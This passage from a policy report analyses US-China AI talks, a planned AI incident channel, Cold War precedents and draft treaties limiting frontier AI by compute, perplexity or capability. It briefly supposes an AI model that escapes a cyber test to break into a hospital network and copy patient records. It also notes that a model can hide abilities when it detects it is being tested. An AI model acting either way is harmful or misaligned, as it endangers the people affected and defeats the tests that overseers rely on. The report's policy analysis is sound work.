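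Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more easily work together on verification methods and common protocols. A method for proving how much compute a company used in training does not make any model more capable, although inspectors might learn about a data centre's security. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, to guard against hidden weaknesses. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The paper argues about which risks are greater but does not measure them, and it does not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The topics it considers safest may not be the most useful against a criminal who already has a capable model.

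Still, the distinction between results and methods helps with the three threats. The UK AI Security Institute could report that a model had taken over its test network, and what this cost, without publishing how the model did it. American and Chinese institutes could exchange such results and keep the methods secret. A company can prove that it has broken a code by decrypting a test message, without explaining the attack, though a rival would still learn where to look.

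For AI accidents, Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an "AI incident" and agreed rules on what to report and to whom. They also suggest shared standards for protecting model weights, with each company keeping its security measures secret. Neither would require a government to hand over a useful hacker or a secret software flaw. But if a government helped its rival protect model weights, its own spies would find them harder to steal, which may give it a reason not to help the rival protect them well.

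## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. In 2024 they had also affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had promised to slow its companies down or to let the other inspect them. Their accounts of what they agreed differ in places. Only American officials have described the understanding on military decisions that the two presidents reportedly reached in November.

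### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides had different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, and gave its science and technology agencies only a supporting role. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because American technical experts faced a delegation that included political and foreign-policy officials.

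Afterwards, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments announced no concrete result, and they did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi achieved slightly more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting made the same point, so nobody disputes what they said. The statement probably required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also did not cover AI systems that might advise the people making that decision. Lonergan warns that the growing use of AI in both countries' military decision-making creates new risks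 even if people keep the final choice.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe the dialogue as an idea the presidents discussed in May but did not formalise.

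Trade negotiators had also taken over most of the two countries' coordination on AI, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cited Reuters. They met often and had a fairly stable channel, which the diplomats and scientists involved in 2024 had lacked. The analysis predicted that the talks would therefore lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The Chinese report of the meeting, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called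 the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

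The White House text is almost the same, but it uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese text has "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, though Xinhua's list did not use it. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could cause trouble if officials have to decide whether an accident with a fairly weak model belongs in a channel for "SI incidents".

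Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) adds that either country could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its AI models.

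Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or the incident channel, or say whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include what Bessent described, so Beijing may well agree with him, but a Chinese official could still say later that Xi never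 promised anything about weapons.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Proposed notification of AI incidents that threaten national security | The two sides discussed AI |
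| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel on "Super Intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel on "AI", which must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |

### Why this is not arms control

Bessent said in September that the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are meant to increase openness. Under the September commitments, either government could still double its compute, train a far more capable model and use it to plan a war, and the most serious breach it could commit would be failing to report an accident.

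The Shenzhen understanding is a harder case. It would restrict how the two armed forces behave, so it counts as arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense. But neither government has said what makes a military action "major", or how closely a human must be involved. An officer could spend an hour studying the evidence or approve a hundred targets in that time, and would be involved either way. UN talks on autonomous weapons have struggled with this question for years. A breach would also be very hard for an outsider to detect, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without human approval, depending on its software. Until both governments publish the same wording, the understanding is best regarded as a statement of intent.

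### What made Cold War channels work

Washington and Moscow built several arrangements of this kind, and three of them resemble what the United States and China are now attempting.

The 1963 hotline required the least. Each government had to keep a terminal working and get incoming messages to its leader quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from Khrushchev had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. The new line used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that the Soviet navy would not mistake them for a strike force. Leaders could still lie over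 the hotline. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although those troops had just killed its leader.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required more of the American and Soviet navies. Their ships and aircraft had harassed one another for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the agreement, captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations, use common signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each navy had to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents, usually in private.

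The naval agreement reduced dangerous encounters without limiting the size of either navy. It probably lasted because both navies had ships and sailors to lose, and because professionals ran it without much political attention. It was less useful when a collision was deliberate. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, even though the captains understood one another, because the Soviet government thought the American ships had no right to be there.

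The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which mostly handled routine communication. Staff in Washington and Moscow worked around the clock and exchanged notices in standard formats, such as advance warnings of missile tests. The two sides sent more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. Leaders still had the hotline for emergencies. The centers' advantage was that their staff knew the forms and equipment and had counterparts who answered every day. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the treaty notices stopped, but Moscow said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

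In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use this last system's centres for urgent messages about cyber incidents that might look like attacks. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The Russians sent a noncommittal reply. By then Russian hackers had already done much of the damage, on orders from their own government, so there was no misunderstanding for the link to clear up.

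### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had direct lines since the late 1990s, but their record is poor. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan with 24 people aboard. American diplomats again spent many hours trying to find someone in authority who would talk. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

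The equipment worked in these cases, but Chinese officials often will not speak until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. An AI channel could have the same problems, particularly if the first alert arrives when relations are bad.

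In better examples, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and the Chinese general took both calls. Military talks resumed after a summit in late 2023. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Washington tightened its chip controls two weeks later, but naval officers still began talks in Shanghai two days after that, on 18 November, to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). These talks are the closest thing the two countries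 have to the Soviet–American naval reviews.

### One alert, from start to finish

Suppose an American company is testing whether its new model can break into computers. Someone leaves the test system connected to the internet, as happened in several tests in 2026, and the model enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies part of a patient database, and the system that schedules operations fails. The company's engineers notice unusual traffic two hours later and shut the model down.

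They would first need to know whether they must report the incident. The proposal Bessent described in September covered threats to national security, and an intrusion at one hospital might not qualify. His November speech referred to "serious" incidents, but neither government has published a definition. A threshold based on the target would be easier to apply than one based on harm, since engineers can often see what kind of network a model entered long before anyone knows what the intrusion did. The two governments could list hospitals, power, water and banking, and require an alert for any unauthorised entry. They would also have to require companies to tell their own governments within hours. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that the plan so far leaves out the private sector.

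The American government must then contact someone in Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel. The Treasury and the Chinese trade team have run the talks, but trade negotiators do not usually read network logs or work overnight. A permanent office on each side, like the risk reduction centres, would be better if it had authority to acknowledge an alert at once and wake people who can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

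A useful alert would include the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the model used, the systems it is known to have entered, what its operators had told it to do, and whether it is still running. The company could leave out its model weights and testing methods. It is harder to decide whether to disclose the flaw the model exploited, because the hospital needs to know about it to repair its network, but American intelligence may be using the same flaw elsewhere in China. If Washington withholds it, the Chinese may reasonably wonder what else Washington left out. The governments could agree in advance that an alert must contain enough information to stop the damage, even if it reveals a flaw that one of them would prefer to keep secret.

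The Chinese government would still have to decide whether the intrusion was really an accident, since a spy caught inside the hospital's network would say the same thing. An essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that other powers could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. Chinese investigators could compare the alert with the hospital's own logs to see whether the model had searched for the records of officials or soldiers, and whether the activity stopped when the company said it did.

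The timing of an alert is also evidence, because an intelligence agency has little reason to reveal an intrusion that nobody has noticed. An example with invented figures shows the effect. Beijing initially considers an attack and an accident equally likely, and believes that Washington would send an alert before the hospital noticed anything in 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks. An early alert then lowers the probability of an attack from 50 to about 6 per cent. If no alert comes before the hospital discovers the intrusion, the probability rises to about 83 per cent. One danger of promising warnings is therefore that silence becomes suspicious. If American companies are slow and only 20 per cent of accidents produce an early alert, silence raises the probability of an attack only to 54 per cent, but an early alert lowers it only to 20 per cent. A channel will therefore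 reassure the other side only if companies can detect what their models are doing.

The two governments should also agree on what happens after an alert. China might acknowledge it within an hour and refrain from retaliating or making public accusations for a fixed period, while the United States preserves the logs and sends a fuller report within a few days. They would also need to agree on who pays for repairs. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States apologised and paid compensation, including $28 million for the embassy, but Beijing never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Explanations and compensation may therefore keep a crisis from growing even if the two sides still disagree about who was to blame.

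In the reverse case, criminals in a third country might use a Chinese open-weight model to break into a hospital in Ohio without the developer or the Chinese government knowing. A channel that carried only warnings from the model's home country would then provide none. The United States would also need to be able to send questions through the channel, and China would need to be willing to answer them.

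### Distrust, and the case for talking anyway

Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want new rules. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi said at the White House that same day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*). Yet he had agreed with Xi in September to set up the dialogue and the incident channel. He seems to object mainly to global rules and limits on American companies, and an incident channel with one other country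 imposes neither.

American policy gives Beijing other reasons for suspicion. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. The chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. When Bessent described the understanding on military decisions, he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A September essay from Tsinghua CISS concedes that Beijing, for its part, has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to propose most of it.

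Placing AI within the trade talks also creates a risk that either government might hold up the incident channel to win concessions on tariffs or chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. But senior officials from both countries currently meet most often in the trade talks, so moving AI elsewhere could mean that nobody senior works on it. A sensible compromise would be to let the trade negotiators set up the channel and then hand it to a technical office that keeps working when the trade talks break down.

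George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects the substance to come "only after mutual trust is built". But Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. An expert quoted by China Daily makes a similar argument, citing the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

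The history mostly supports Sun. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline eight months after nearly going to war over Cuba. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, the same month that American aircraft mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Chen is probably right about the more sensitive parts of the dialogue, such as exchanging methods for testing models, where each side could learn something that helps it compete. The channel requires much less, but each side needs an office that answers messages. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could name those offices and order a daily test message without settling anything else.

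## What would a treaty limiting frontier AI contain?

The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 do not limit what AI either country can build. A treaty limiting frontier AI would have to state what its members give up, how to measure it, who can change the terms and when the limits end. No government has published such a text, but researchers have. The most complete draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

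The main alternative is Plan A, which *AI 2040* sets out as a year-by-year story. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit group of forecasters. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both groups think a race to superintelligence could easily end in human extinction, so they accept sacrifices that a less worried government would refuse.

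### A low ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A developer that wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would first have to show its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

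A separate ceiling of 10^23 operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these were open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. A treaty could still limit how much people improve them.

The main ceiling was low even in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, then near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods would get more out of each operation by the time a treaty took effect. They point out that the naval treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, so they had to scrap dozens of large warships.

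Governments could enforce such a ceiling only if they knew where the chips were. The draft therefore requires the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, number and serial numbers of these chips. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would retain their chips and could keep running existing models.

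The figure of 16 follows from the training ceilings. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist could stay outside the system. They need about two years to perform 10^24, so a secret group could break the main rule only very slowly. The deadline looks optimistic, however, because an appendix to the same draft expects governments to register the largest clusters on the first day but the smallest only in the second year.

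The most controversial clauses restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut them about sevenfold. A ceiling on compute alone would therefore only delay dangerous models. The draft would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would also forbid members to fund, teach or publish the research it bans outright. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue.

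The draft sketches six stages, so governments would not have to accept all this at once. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks or hospitals with AI. In the second, they open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. They negotiate the ceilings in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the secure lines in the second stage, but neither government has promised the reports or the warnings.

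### A ceiling that rises

Plan A would let AI advance, but slowly and in public. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. According to the blog post *Executive summary*, each country first declares its compute, the whole world then stops training new models during a long negotiation, and training later resumes under common rules.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the rules would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train more capable models in these data centres, under a capability limit that both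 countries raise at the same time.

The ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising around 2035, when models match the most brilliant people. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities, lasting until about 2040. Meanwhile, researchers keep the models in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

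Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as New START did. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cheat could use the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. And as algorithms improve, smaller clusters become dangerous.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the deal itself would make a collapse more dangerous. Compute keeps growing under the plan, by about a hundred times by 2033 and another hundred by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes AI's self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, a burst of progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the same burst would take less than a day. This is a serious weakness, because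 the plan cites the fragility of such deals as a reason for hurrying. A participant in the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a variant that would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Publish research or ban it

The two plans differ most over research. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project argues that this openness lets every government see what is happening. It also expects dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, so that no company gains overwhelming power.

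One critic in the discussion replied that researchers who publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on large data centres would then be useless. The critic would allow only people with security clearances to work on advanced AI, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

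Secrecy helps most against small actors, while openness makes it easier for the two powers to watch each other. Neither removes the danger if very little hardware is enough to build dangerous AI. Another participant in the discussion thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress pays off only with large amounts of compute. If that is right, publication is a reasonable risk.

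### Members, benefits and changes

Both plans would leave the main decisions to the United States and China. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council would appoint the head of the technical body and approve inspections. It would act only by consensus, so either country could block a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could alter the ceilings at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, even if other treaty members objected, although all members would meet every three years to review the treaty.

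Ordinary members would gain the right to own and make AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty could not buy them. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Plan A offers more to other countries that follow the rules. They would receive data centres on their own territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they would have hardly any vote. Alexander calls their inclusion a nice gesture, because no other country can do much with AI by itself.

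The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks Beijing might agree, partly because an enforced tie would be better for China than losing the race. An American president would have to believe that reducing the shared danger was worth giving up the lead.

### When the limits should end

Lennart Finke (2026) asks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how a government would know when to relax the limit, a question most proposals leave for later. The answer depends on what states might want the limit to achieve, such as keeping AI under human control, preventing its misuse, preserving nuclear deterrence or avoiding mass unemployment.

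Each of these purposes implies a different condition for raising the limit. A limit meant to keep AI under control should rise once researchers can show that a more capable model will stay controllable. If the fear is an engineered pandemic, governments could raise the limit once they have good enough vaccines and controls on DNA orders, even if the control problem is unsolved. But if each side mainly fears that the other will use AI to dominate it, progress in safety research gives neither a reason to raise the limit. Party leaders worried about their hold on power might never be satisfied by a technical result. Two governments could therefore agree to the same limit for different reasons and discover only years later that they disagree about when to raise it.

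Past treaties offer little guidance on when a treaty limiting frontier AI should end. Finke surveyed eight cases, from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the agreement to end. Their exit terms mainly covered members that wanted to leave early.

Finke then compares conditions for raising a ceiling on compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may be just as great when it arrives, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would show only that the permitted systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could cause an accident on purpose. Proof of better safety research and stronger defences would be the most accurate test, but experts do not agree on what would count as enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement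 during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions after safety researchers had succeeded for years, experts had reached a consensus and a monitored global project existed to build AI carefully. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, a deadlock would keep the ceiling in place, whereas under Finke's terms it would let the treaty expire. Each government would probably want to know which outcome it was accepting before it discussed any number.

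The rules on withdrawal differ just as much. Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to give members time to respond if an outside country starts to catch up. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. The other draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A great power would be unlikely to comply when it most distrusted the other members, so the clause may be more useful as a warning than as a procedure.

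| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training compute, chips and research | Capability, within audited data centres | Training compute |
| Threshold | 10^24 operations, with permission needed above 10^22 | A rising ceiling, held at the level of the most brilliant people from about 2035 | No figure |
| Members | The United States and China decide, and all countries may join | The United States and China decide, and others follow | NATO members and China |
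| What other members gain | Legal access to AI chips | Data centres, models and a share of the wealth | No specific benefit |
| How terms change | Both powers must agree | Both powers raise the ceiling together | Members agree on conditions |
| How it ends | No end date | Superintelligence in about 2040 | After five years, or seven if extended |

### How much compute does a frontier model need?

A ceiling on training compute has the great advantage that a government can know the size of a planned run before it starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and new information has made it a less convincing one. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders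 had usually guessed higher. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many of the models had used far less compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic publishes rare loss curves, revealing three generations of powerful internal models").

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Most of these Claude models would have fallen below that threshold, but the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would have banned any that used more than 10^24 operations. But a model forbidden under their draft might now be fairly easy to train in secret. The table uses their assumption that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second.

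| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 200 years |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. A model at Anthropic's upper figure would take four months to train on a cluster near the smallest size that intelligence services can reliably find. The cluster's chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. Many governments could afford that, which also weakens both plans' assumption that countries other than the United States and China matter little.

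Better algorithms would reduce the requirement further. If the number of operations needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^24 in a little over four years and 10^22 in a little over eight. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. This is the strongest argument for restricting research as well as compute, despite the drawbacks.

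Plan A is more exposed to hidden clusters because it requires companies to publish their methods. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong within a day of Kaplan's article, makes this point. The plan assumes that auditors will watch every cluster large enough to use the published algorithms, and backslashN fears that this may already be untrue. If a hypothetical country owned chips equal to five million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of them, the hidden chips would equal 75,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

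A low ceiling on compute could still slow the invention of new models, though it would do less to prevent others from copying them once the methods were public. A reply to backslashN notes that the statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. According to 凤凰网, the figure also describes single training runs, and it leaves out the many experiments by which a company learns how to train a good model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade is for a hidden programme that has to advance far beyond the permitted frontier, which takes much more than repeating one known run.

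### Perplexity, capability and research

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that does not depend on compute. It shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

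On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

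Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-meaning system if it were far beyond their understanding. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up control of the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But the proposal is an appeal to companies and includes no way to make a reluctant one comply.

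Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers also watch loss while a model trains, so they could stop a run as it approached a limit.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he described three drawbacks. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from its results, and which produces much of a modern model's ability. A limit on loss would push companies to do more of this later training. Companies could also easily evade the limit, for example by moving some of the learning from text into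 the later stage, where the limit would not apply.

A treaty that limited models by their perplexity would need a common test for American and Chinese models, in English and Chinese, because perplexity depends on the text that testers choose. Inspectors would have to keep the test text secret, or a developer could train its model to do badly on that text alone.

Limits on what models can do would address the danger most directly. Finke suggests forbidding systems that can copy themselves, carry out serious cyberattacks or do a large share of today's intellectual work without human help. Such limits might never need to be lifted, because they would prohibit the dangerous abilities themselves. Scher and colleagues would also prefer them, but note that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A test can show that a model exceeds a limit only once the model exists and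 can be stolen. Tests can also miss abilities, particularly if a model can detect that it is being tested.

Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, its loss while it is under way, and the model's capability only afterwards. A treaty could therefore use compute to decide which runs inspectors examine, loss to decide when developers must stop and test, and capability to decide whether they may continue. The rules would have to cover models that companies do not release. The charts Kaplan published included three unreleased models, and the one from November was well ahead of anything Anthropic sold.

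Research activity is the hardest thing to define. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to follow. But millions or tens of millions of people probably have basic knowledge of AI. Counting researchers will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

### The staff letter and "pacing"

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not call for an immediate halt.

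The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to pace this automation is a good response. It found real support for the first claim. The length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, the research group METR projected that AI would do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

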